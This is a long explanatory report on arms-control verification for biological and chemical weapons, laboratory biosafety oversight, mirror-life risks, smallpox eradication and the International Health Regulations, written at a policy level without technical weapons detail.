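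The Biological Weapons Convention does not provide for inspections. Britain's draft would have let the United Nations investigate alleged breaches, but under the final text a member that suspects another can only consult it or complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union would not have accepted inspections on its territory anyway. The United States was willing to accept a treaty without inspections because it had already decided that it did not want biological weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did.

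The Biological Weapons Convention is weak evidence that danger leads states to cooperate. The American government gave up its biological weapons partly because it feared where the technology might lead, but it did so alone and more than two years before the treaty. A state that values a weapon usually wants proof that its rival has given it up too, so the treaty's lack of inspectors suggests that Washington thought it was losing little.

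### The Soviet programme and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

The Soviet government signed the ban on biological weapons and then expanded its own programme. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that looked like a civilian drug enterprise. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. Some former officials have said they assumed that the Americans were cheating as well, and there were no inspections that could have shown them otherwise.

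In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. In 1980 American officials said they suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but the convention gave them no way to inspect the site. Several Western scientists found the meat explanation plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had argued for the ban in 1969.

In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. A team led by Meselson then interviewed survivors and the families of the dead, and mapped where the victims had been in the daytime. On 2 April, most had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military compound, and farm animals had died further along the same line. Meselson's team identified at least 66 deaths. An American official put the death toll above 100 in a speech, New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity,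 Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*.

Two senior scientists from the programme had defected, one to Britain in 1989 and one to the United States in 1992. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to visit one another's sites, but the visits gradually stopped after Russia kept its military laboratories closed to visitors. According to the same speech, the government under Vladimir Putin went back to denying that the Soviet programme had ever existed. The official also alleged that Russia showed no sign of having got rid of the programme.

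### The protocol that the United States rejected

Sverdlovsk and Iraq's hidden programme persuaded most members that the convention needed a way to check compliance. They began negotiating an inspection protocol in 1995, and by 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a draft of about 200 pages. Members would have declared their most relevant sites, such as biodefence laboratories and vaccine factories. A new organisation would have made short visits to randomly chosen declared sites and could have investigated a suspected breach at a member's request.

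In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that no amount of editing would save it. It gave three main reasons:

- The visits would not catch a cheat, who could do illegal work at an undeclared site or clean up before the visitors arrived.
- They would endanger the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories.
- Other members would use the protocol to attack Western controls on exports of biological equipment.

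Supporters, including the European Union, had never claimed that visits would find every violation. They thought a weapons programme would be riskier for a government that could not hide it inside a declared laboratory, and that a right to investigate would have been useful after an outbreak like the one in Sverdlovsk. Some also complained that the United States was calling the visits too weak after its own negotiators had insisted on weakening them.

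A simple calculation shows that the American doubts about accuracy were serious. Suppose that one laboratory in 1,000 is doing illegal work, that inspectors recognise it 80% of the time, and that they wrongly suspect 5% of lawful laboratories. If they visit all 1,000, they will suspect about 51, of which on average fewer than one will be guilty. If a second team checks every suspect and makes its mistakes independently, about one in five of the laboratories that both teams suspect will be guilty. Repeated visits help a good deal, but a government could still plausibly claim to be innocent.

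The tradeoff between transparency and security is also especially severe in biodefence, because an inspector who learns which diseases a country can defend itself against also learns which it cannot. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the United States had been running secret biodefence projects that another government might easily have taken for weapons work.

A few weeks later, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. In December, George W. Bush's administration nevertheless proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. In 2009 a senior official in the Obama administration also argued against a binding protocol, saying it "would not achieve meaningful verification or greater security", according to Tucker's *Seeking Biosecurity Without Verification*. Other governments had their own objections, especially about export controls, so the draft might have failed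 even with American support.

### How the chemical ban works

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, took effect in 1997 and now has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026). Israel has signed but not ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks compliance in four ways:

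1. *Declarations.* Within 30 days of joining, a state declares its chemical weapons and the plants that made them. Each year it also declares factories that make or handle certain chemicals above set quantities. Three lists rank these chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much civilian industry needs them.
2. *Supervised destruction.* Inspectors check the declared weapons, seal the stores and stay on site while a plant burns or neutralises the contents.
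3. *Routine inspections.* Inspectors visit declared factories, compare the records with the equipment and look for listed chemicals that should not be there. In a normal year they visit about 240 of nearly 5,000 factories, or one in twenty, and go more often to the riskier ones.
4. *Challenge inspections.* Any member can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The accused government may cover sensitive equipment but cannot refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

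In nearly thirty years no government has requested a challenge inspection. A government that requested one might have to reveal the source of its suspicion, the accused state might demand an inspection in return, and if inspectors found nothing, a guilty state would seem to be cleared. Governments have mostly preferred to raise their doubts privately.

With a staff of only about 500, somewhat over a hundred of them inspectors, the OPCW has verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents that eight countries declared. Russia finished destroying its stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes in 2017. The United States finished destroying its nearly 28,000 tonnes in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. Other members tolerated the delay because they could see the destruction plants working.

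The convention was only partly responsible for this. In 1985 Congress ordered the Army to destroy most of its old chemical weapons, and in 1990 Washington and Moscow agreed to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. But the convention led both countries to eliminate their stocks entirely, and it brought in others that had made no such promise, including India. Unlike the 1969 renunciation, it also let each government see that the others were destroying their weapons.

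### Syria and poisonings by states

In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The United States put the death toll at more than 1,400 and threatened to bomb Syria, which was not a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan under which Bashar al-Assad's government joined the convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents. Ships had taken the declared chemicals out of the country by June 2014, while the civil war continued.

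Syria's declaration was incomplete. International investigators found that Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017, and they blamed the government for several chlorine attacks. Chlorine purifies drinking water and is on none of the three lists, but the Chemical Weapons Convention also bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, which includes dropping chlorine on a town from a helicopter. In 2017, Russia used its veto to end the joint United Nations and OPCW investigation. The next year, the OPCW's members voted to let its staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights.

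None of this made Assad give up what he had hidden. The work resumed only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024. The new government has cooperated, and the OPCW has restored Syria's rights. In August 2026 it oversaw the destruction of 42 munitions, according to the FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

States have also used nerve agents for murder. North Korean agents used one to kill the half-brother of the country's leader, Kim Jong-un, in Malaysia in 2017. Britain says that Russia used nerve agents of the Novichok family in Salisbury in 2018 and against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. It says the Salisbury attack led to the death of a local woman, Dawn Sturgess. It also thinks it highly likely that Russia killed Navalny in 2024 with the toxin epibatidine. Russia denies all of this. OPCW laboratories confirmed nerve agents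 in both Novichok cases, and members added the Novichok family to the list of the most dangerous chemicals in 2019. Factory inspections were never likely to stop such attacks, because an assassin needs so little poison.

Police may lawfully use tear gas, but the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids it as a method of warfare. In November 2026 Ukraine published a report accusing Russian forces of using it on the battlefield. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain called the report's methodology credible and asked the OPCW to identify those responsible. OPCW laboratories had earlier found tear gas in samples that Ukraine supplied, but did not identify who had used it.

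The response to these breaches has been mild. The European Union's chemical weapons sanctions freeze the assets of 31 people and six organisations, and in October 2026 the EU extended the scheme to 2031, according to the Ukrainian outlet Інше ТВ's *ЄС продовжив санкційний механізм щодо застосування хімічної зброї до 2031 року* (2026). Russia is still a member of the OPCW. The chemical ban has worked well for detecting breaches but much less well for responding to them when the culprit is a great power or is protected by one.

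### Why only the chemical ban has inspectors

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1975 | 1997 |
| Members | 189 | 193 |
| How the ban is drawn | By purpose | By purpose, with lists to guide inspectors |
| Permanent staff | About four | About 500 |
| Regular checks | Members' own yearly reports | Declarations and inspections |

Detectability explains more of the difference between the two bans than their dependence on purpose, which they share. An army that wants to fight with nerve gas needs hundreds or thousands of tonnes of it, along with factories and guarded depots whose contents an inspector can weigh. Biological agents reproduce, so a state could destroy its whole stock in front of witnesses and grow another later. Detectability also fits the chemical ban's record, which is good on arsenals and poor on the small amounts needed for murder. But it does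 not explain why so few members of the biological ban submit the reports they are supposed to make every year on their laboratories and vaccine plants. According to CBW Events' *Slow reading* (2025), a record 117 members, or 62%, had reported by early December 2025.

The American chemical and drug industries took opposite positions on inspections. Chemical manufacturers helped to design those for the Chemical Weapons Convention and lobbied the Senate to ratify it. The convention restricts trade with countries that have not joined, so they stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in exports if the United States stayed out. Drug companies opposed routine visits under the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. They feared that a visitor could steal a production strain, which may be the result of years of research, by taking a trace too small to see. Their opposition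 helps to explain why the United States rejected the protocol in 2001, although the government also had its own secrets to protect. It does not explain why the convention was agreed without inspections in 1972, because nobody was asking to inspect drug companies then.

The biological ban came first because generals considered chemical weapons more useful. They had seen gas work in several wars and wanted to keep it until they knew that the other side had none, so a chemical ban took two more decades and had to include inspection. The Soviet leaders, however, had broadly the same science as Nixon's advisers and decided that biological weapons were worth having. Each government judges for itself how useful a weapon is, and other governments could not tell from its signature on a treaty what it had decided.

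Timing also helped the chemical negotiators. Mikhail Gorbachev's government accepted challenge inspections in 1987, after decades of Soviet refusals. Iraq's gas attacks on Iranian troops, and in March 1988 on the Kurdish town of Halabja, showed that the old taboo was failing. By the time negotiators finished the text in 1992, the Cold War was over. A biological treaty written that year might well have had inspectors too. But diplomats in Geneva were still working on the biological protocol when the US Senate approved the chemical convention in 1997, and the protocol failed anyway. Timing made inspections politically possible in the 1990s, but the biological treaty probably went without them because it is hard to tell a weapons laboratory from a lawful one.

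### The working group on compliance

For twenty years after 2001, the members of the Biological Weapons Convention barely discussed verification. In 2022 they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with compliance as one of its seven subjects. The group must report to a review conference in 2027 and can decide only by consensus, so any single state can block the result.

The group missed its December 2025 deadline. Russia then blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting, which ended within a day. In February 2026, the share of the draft report that delegates had agreed at least informally rose from about 60% to 75%, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that the share had reached 93.5% by the end of the August session, and that nearly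 all the passages on compliance had formal approval. All the agreed text is provisional, since no government has to stand by it if the whole report fails.

The agreed text would have the 2027 conference set up another working group to study possible verification measures. It would not create any inspections. Delegates have also argued for years over what that group may examine. The United States wants it to look only at the articles that ban weapons and require their destruction. Others want it to cover every provision, including the promise to share biological technology for peaceful purposes. That would let them challenge a country that refuses an export licence. In August the United States also questioned the words "legally-binding", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), which names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent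 sessions.

NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also lists export controls among the most contested questions. Members have disagreed about them for decades, and the disagreement has little to do with how much anyone fears an epidemic.

The last session is due on 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have privately begun to wonder whether the 1925 Geneva Protocol might be a better basis for investigating the use of biological weapons.

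### Verification by AI

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised nearly everyone, because the United States had ended the 2001 talks. Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025).

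The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) reports that the White House published no document explaining the system and that American diplomats submitted no working paper to the December meetings. They instead held a lunchtime event, which UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025) had advertised as covering verification. At the event, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He did not mention verification until the last paragraph of his remarks, and he did not connect it with AI.

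The idea has since narrowed further in scope. In August 2026 the United States and Germany held another event in Geneva, on "near-term, practical applications" of AI in carrying out the convention, according to UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. Longer-term uses would require more mature models and better data.

Better models alone would not be enough. An AI system can search trade records, satellite images and scientific papers far faster than a human analyst, and might flag a purchase that makes no sense for a vaccine factory. But it cannot examine what a government withholds, and a programme run like Biopreparat would leave plausible civilian records. In the example of the 1,000 laboratories, a system that cut false suspicions from 5% to 0.1% would still accuse slightly more innocent laboratories than guilty ones. An accused government would also want to know who trained the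 system and on what data, and Iran or Russia would be unlikely to accept an American model's findings.

Fluegel agrees that AI cannot close the gap by itself, but thinks diplomats should have used the interest Trump showed in the speech to win American support for smaller improvements. By December 2025 he was warning that the chance was slipping away. The American objections in August suggest that he was right to worry, because a government that intended to build a verification system would have little reason to object to merely studying binding rules.

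## Oversight of dangerous laboratory research

A laboratory can start an epidemic by accident. In 1977 an influenza virus that had disappeared twenty years earlier returned and spread around the world. Its genes had hardly changed in the meantime, so many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Yet no international body routinely inspects civilian work on dangerous pathogens, except at the two laboratories that hold smallpox. Governments oversee most of the rest, often through agencies that fund research, which have little power over work they don't fund.

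### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but he postponed the experiment after colleagues warned that it might spread cancer. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on the riskiest work of this kind, and as far as anyone knows, everyone complied.

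In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most research on recombinant DNA should resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, but that a few experiments should not be done. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, based guidelines on this agreement in 1976 and required its grantees to follow them.

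Several things made this easier than arms control. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on public grants, and no company yet had a product to protect. A scientist lost little by pausing for some months as long as rivals paused too, and rivals could hardly cheat, since they had to publish their results to get credit. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme, whose staff did not need to publish.

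The participants also hoped to prevent stricter rules from politicians. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months. NIH began to relax its guidelines in the late 1970s, once experience suggested that the early fears were exaggerated. The scientists had paused work they wanted to do because they thought it might be dangerous, but only for a short time.

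### The influenza experiments and the funding pause

Later disputes have mostly concerned gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Much of this research is harmless, but the disputes are about work that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease.

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, though it rarely passed from person to person. Supporters said the results would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Critics said an accident could start a pandemic.

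In December 2011 an American advisory board asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to leave out key details from two influenza papers. The next month 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in research, but it lasted a year. During the pause, participants at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting favoured full publication, the American board reversed its advice, and both papers had appeared by June 2012. Unlike Berg's group, these researchers stopped after the crucial experiments, and they decided for themselves when to resume.

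American government laboratories had a series of accidents in 2014. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). In October the White House responded by pausing new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause affected 21 projects, ten of which NIH later exempted. It ended in December 2017, when a new system required a government panel to review the riskiest proposals before they were funded.

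### American rules since 2024

In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, it combined the rules on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential and the rules on "dual-use research of concern", meaning peaceful work that others could readily misuse. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 120 days to revise or replace it.

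The order also suspended federal funding for the most dangerous experiments. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists notices from May and June 2025 that carried out the suspension. But the new policy did not appear by the September deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

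The replacement, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It sorts research as follows:

| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, and could seriously harm society | Banned |
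| Work that could potentially have such an outcome | Allowed if an independent body finds that it does not belong in the banned group |
| Work in a "country of concern", or abroad by an institution or person of concern | Banned |
| Other risky work in countries with inadequate oversight | Allowed after an assessment of the risk |

The old rules relied partly on lists of pathogens, while the new ones are based on what an experiment might produce. They therefore cover organisms that nobody has made yet, much as the Biological Weapons Convention does. They also leave more to judgement, because the first two categories differ only in how likely the outcome is. The researcher makes the first assessment and must sign it. The independent body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is not dangerous, so at least three-quarters of false declarations would probably escape an audit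 in any year. A researcher or institution caught breaking the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The ban applies only to federal money. An institution that takes federal funds must also report dangerous work that others pay for, while one that takes none is "strongly encouraged" to follow the policy. The order called for a strategy on privately funded work within 180 days, but the policy says only that officials will explore further measures and that stopping all such work will require legislation. The policy also exempts purely computational research, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved.

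The policy gave agencies until mid-October to set up the independent body and until mid-November to issue guidance. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review panels. In September two specialists were still collecting comments on what the guidance should say, according to Pandora Report's *Syria’s Chemical Weapons Legacy, US Dual-Use Oversight & WHO Biorisk Education* (2026).

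### Laboratories in other countries

The WHO publishes a manual on laboratory safety and in 2022 added a framework for overseeing dual-use research. In May 2024 its members adopted a resolution urging one another to manage laboratory risks better. In September 2026 the WHO launched a tool for countries to assess their own rules. All of this is voluntary. *Assessing global pandemic risks from emerging infectious diseases*, a modelling study, notes that no global body regulates laboratories' compliance with the WHO's guidelines.

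The highest of the four laboratory biosafety levels, BSL-4, is for deadly contagious pathogens with few or no treatments, such as the Ebola virus. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023*, the latest edition of the main survey, counted 51 BSL-4 laboratories in operation, three under construction and 15 planned, in 27 countries. About three-quarters are or will be in cities.

Of the 27 countries, 21 scored high on biosafety (preventing accidents) and 12 on biosecurity (preventing theft and misuse). Only one, which Medical Brief identifies as Canada, had a national law on dual-use research. That law covers experiments even without government funding. Three countries relied on review by funding agencies, and 22 had no oversight of dual-use research.

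These scores measure what governments have written down. The survey did not measure whether laboratories follow the rules. GAO, the US congressional auditor, also did not check this when it compared G20 members' biosafety documents.

The BSL-4 count also excludes much of the work in dispute. Researchers have done gain-of-function experiments in BSL-3 laboratories with extra precautions. No international standard exists for these precautions. King's College London found 57 such laboratories, two of them not yet operating. Ordinary BSL-3 laboratories are far more common. The review *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a count of 3,515 in 149 countries, nearly half of them in the United States, and reports that no comprehensive international register exists.

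### Screening DNA orders

Researchers can order custom DNA from companies. Many of these companies compare each order with the genes of known pathogens and check who the customer is. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, has claimed that its members hold about 80% of the market. Most of this screening is voluntary, and King's College London found rules requiring it in only two of the 27 countries it examined.

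That 80% overstates the protection, because a malicious buyer can look for a supplier in the other 20%. Screening also puts careful companies at a disadvantage, because they pay for checks that less careful competitors skip. Governments can reduce that disadvantage through conditions on public money. A 2024 American framework required federally funded scientists to buy from companies that screen, but it didn't cover other buyers. The order of May 2025 called for a revised version with enforcement within 90 days, according to PolicyRisk, but that deadline also passed without one.

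### The two smallpox repositories

The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977. The next year a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox, and investigators traced the virus to a laboratory in her building. Dozens of laboratories still had samples of the virus. Over the next few years they destroyed their samples or handed them over, until only two declared stocks remained, one at the CDC in Atlanta and one in the Soviet Union that is now at the Vector institute in Siberia.

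The WHO normally sends international teams to inspect both laboratories every two years. The teams examine containment, security, training and the handling of the virus, and the WHO publishes their reports. A separate WHO committee considers whether proposed experiments with the live virus are worth doing, and has to approve them.

The smallpox inspection system has lasted through very bad relations between Washington and Moscow, probably because it requires little of them. There are only two sites, both hosts have consented, and each government learns something about the other's laboratory. No other country needs the virus to treat patients. However, the inspectors have no right to look for undeclared stocks, such as the vials found at NIH in 2014, which had been there for decades.

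### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands, but living things mostly use only one. They build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would reverse all of this.

In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants almost unhindered. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it. The 38 signatories included scientists who had hoped to create mirror life themselves, and most had at first been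 sceptical of the danger. They estimated that creating mirror life was at least ten years away and asked funders not to support such work. They also proposed preventing anyone from making certain precursors, such as a complete mirror genome.

The warning about mirror organisms is based on inference. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported one scientist's complaint that the warning included too little about how the immune system might respond and which drugs might work. Researchers can test how immune cells react to individual mirror molecules, but nobody could settle how they would react to a whole mirror organism without making one.

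The response since then has been quick by the standards of diplomacy. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a commentary in The Straits Times by hosts of a conference in Singapore in September 2026, describes the main steps. In March a scientific board that advises the UN Secretary-General called the risks "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum on rules. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a worldwide moratorium, but no binding international ban exists. The American policy of July counts creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so the funding ban covers it.

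The ability to make mirror life may also be getting closer. In 2026 a team at the University of Minnesota reported that "SpudCell", which it assembled from non-living chemicals, can copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. SpudCell is not mirror life, but Internazionale's *Meglio non passare attraverso lo specchio* (2026) reports that George Church, one of the signatories, considers it a significant advance. The commentary also cites a warning by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that a sufficiently powerful AI system could shorten the time considerably.

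The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which already existed when experts raised the alarm and which gave their owners a strategic advantage. Mirror bacteria seem to offer few benefits, so governments give up little by holding back. The case is therefore a good opportunity for restraint but an easy test of it, since the United States has refused to fund something that few people still wanted.

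Deciding which earlier stages of the work to allow is harder, because mirror molecules are useful. The body breaks them down slowly, and more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid. Scientists disagree about how close to a living mirror cell research should be allowed to come. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Weigh the Risks of 'Mirror Life'* (2025), Kate Adamala, the lead author of the warning, would like a treaty but thinks one is unlikely. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, who is trying to build a mirror version of the cell's protein-making machinery, has called for more dialogue.

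In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) expect that some people may try to make mirror life anyway, because they reject the warnings, trust their own safeguards or want a weapon. They advise the United States to work with China and to promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects another country of trying. Many arms agreements deter breaches by threatening to respond in kind, but a second mirror organism would only add to the danger. The July policy does not forbid international collaboration, but it may make working with China harder. It bans federal funding for life-science research in countries of concern, and the 2025 order named China as one.

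### The case for international inspection

The best argument for international monitoring is that a country running a risky laboratory bears only part of the harm from an accident. Suppose a pandemic would cost the world $10 trillion, and better equipment at one laboratory would cut the annual chance of causing it by one in 100,000. The equipment would be worth $100 million a year to the world. A country that would suffer 1% of the losses gains only $1 million a year, so it has no selfish reason to spend $5 million a year on the equipment.

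King's College London recommends that laboratories adopt ISO 35001, an international standard for managing biological risks, and that governments support an international mechanism to audit compliance. It also recommends that countries review one another's laboratories. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, went further in 2020 and proposed an international agency for biological safety.

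Safety inspections would be easier than the inspections proposed for biological weapons, because inspectors can check air filters, training and accident records without having to prove what anyone intends. The cost would depend on how many laboratories were covered. Visiting the 106 operating BSL-4 and enhanced BSL-3 laboratories every two years would take 53 inspections a year, compared with about 240 factory inspections a year under the chemical weapons ban. Including all 3,515 ordinary BSL-3 laboratories would add more than 1,700 a year. A small inspectorate is affordable, but a government could keep an enhanced BSL-3 laboratory from being inspected by not describing it as enhanced.

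Commercial secrecy matters less than it did in the dispute over biological weapons inspections, because only two of the 66 BSL-4 laboratories with known owners are private. Most of the others belong to public health agencies. Thirteen are mainly for defence, and their governments would worry about what a visitor might learn. Scientists also object that reviews delay useful work. NIH had to exempt almost half the projects affected by the 2014 pause, so their objection has some merit against broad bans on experiments, but less against a safety visit every two years.

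Sovereignty is the hardest objection to overcome, especially after an outbreak, when inspectors may find evidence that the host country was responsible for deaths around the world. In July 2021 China rejected a WHO plan that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan, where the first known cases of Covid-19 appeared. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group said that most of the available evidence supported an animal source, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident without information that China had not shared. Routine inspections agreed in advance would be less accusatory, and in Wuhan they would have produced records from before the outbreak.

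No laboratory accident has yet pushed governments to agree on oversight. Governments agreed treaties quickly after Chernobyl, partly because nobody could deny where the fallout came from, but even those treaties created no inspectors. The origins of the 1977 influenza and of Covid-19 remain in dispute, so a government that dislikes inspection can still say that laboratories have never caused a pandemic.

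## Pandemic rules and the dispute over pathogen sharing

Governments have cooperated better against diseases that nobody blames on a laboratory. They eradicated smallpox, which killed about three in ten people who caught it and is still the only human disease to have been eradicated. But they have not yet agreed on the main bargain of the treaty they wrote in response to COVID-19, which killed millions of people.

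### Smallpox

In May 1958 the Soviet Union sent a delegation to the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO members, for the first time since the WHO's founding ten years earlier. Its leader, the deputy health minister Viktor Zhdanov, called for a global campaign to eradicate smallpox. In *A Pox on Your Narrative*, Manela links the visit to Nikita Khrushchev's policy of "peaceful coexistence" with the West.

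The WHO launched a programme against smallpox, but its members gave it too little money to make much progress. The United States had had no cases since 1949. Its public health agency, the CDC, still thought a traveller would almost inevitably bring the disease back, according to *A Pox on Smallpox* in Issues in Science and Technology. In 1967, when 10 to 15 million people a year were catching smallpox in 31 countries, the WHO began a much larger campaign under an American, Donald Henderson. The United States provided much of the money and the Soviet Union most of the vaccine, according to Bunk, a history website.

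Eradication is a weakest-link problem. Suppose that each infected person would infect five others if nobody were immune. Once more than 80% of people are immune, each case infects fewer than one other person on average, and the disease dies out. If nine countries reach 95% and a tenth with the same population reaches only 50%, the average across all ten is 90.5%, but the disease survives in the tenth country and the other nine have to keep vaccinating. By 1973 smallpox remained in five countries, and the eradication campaign concentrated on them. Its teams searched for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each one, which took far less vaccine than immunising everyone.

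The smallpox eradication campaign cost about $298 million from 1967 to 1979, and the infected countries paid two-thirds of it, according to the Center for Global Development. Every 26 days, the United States saves as much as it contributed, because it no longer has to vaccinate against smallpox or treat it. Indiana University Libraries' *post eradication* quotes Barrett's estimate that the benefits exceeded the costs by more than 400 to 1. Yet the programme was short of money for its first nine years, probably because each donor hoped others would pay.

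*Smallpox Eradication*, by the American think tank CSIS, presents the campaign as a model for the United States and China. The campaign shows that rivals can work together, but it was an easy test of their willingness. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union gave up a weapon or let in inspectors, and neither lost anything if the other did more than its share. Smallpox was also unusually suited to eradication because its rash was easy to recognise, it had no animal host, and one dose of a cheap vaccine gave long protection.

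Polio has been much harder to eradicate. Governments set out in 1988 to end it by 2000 and have cut cases by more than 99%, but wild poliovirus was still circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025. Most infected people have no symptoms, so vaccinators cannot easily find an outbreak and vaccinate the people around it. Armed groups in both countries have also kept vaccinators out of some areas.

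### SARS and the duty to report

Until 2007 international rules required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. SARS, a new disease, appeared in southern China in November 2002. The rules did not require China to report it, and China gave the WHO no figures until the following February. Later that month an infected doctor stayed at a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. SARS killed 774 people before health workers stopped it.

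The WHO had been revising the rules slowly since 1995. After SARS, governments finished the job in two years. They adopted the International Health Regulations in May 2005, and the regulations took effect in June 2007, eventually binding 196 states. Reporting works like this:

1. A government assesses an unusual outbreak within 48 hours of learning about it.
2. It considers whether the effects are serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it could spread abroad and whether it could lead to limits on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, it has 24 hours to notify the WHO. A few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, always count.
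3. The WHO may also use news reports and other unofficial sources. If it asks a government to confirm one, the government has 24 hours to give a first reply.
4. The WHO's director-general, advised by a committee of experts, can declare a public health emergency of international concern and recommend what governments should do.

The regulations also require every country to have the laboratories, staff and plans to detect and contain an outbreak, which is meant to strengthen the least prepared countries. The first deadline was 2012, but by 2014 only about a third of the members claimed to have met the standard, and the WHO was relying on their own reports.

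Enforcement is weak. The WHO's recommendations are not binding, and it cannot fine governments or enter a country to inspect it without that country's consent. A government that restricts travel more than the WHO advises has to explain why, and the WHO can only ask it to reconsider.

### Why a government may wait

A government that reports an outbreak may lose tourists and exports long before it receives any help. In 1994 India reported plague in Surat, and other countries cancelled flights and refused Indian goods, at an estimated cost of nearly $2 billion. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, nearly a quarter of WHO members restricted travel more than the organization had advised.

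Suppose that if a country reports an outbreak, other countries will impose bans that cost it $2 billion. If it waits, there is a 50% chance that the outbreak will fade unnoticed. Otherwise, it suffers the same bans and loses another $1 billion from a larger epidemic. Waiting therefore costs $1.5 billion on average, so a government that considers only its own losses, and not deaths abroad, waits. It would do better to report if the chance of exposure exceeded two-thirds, or if the chance stayed at 50% but other countries limited their bans enough to bring the cost below $1 billion.

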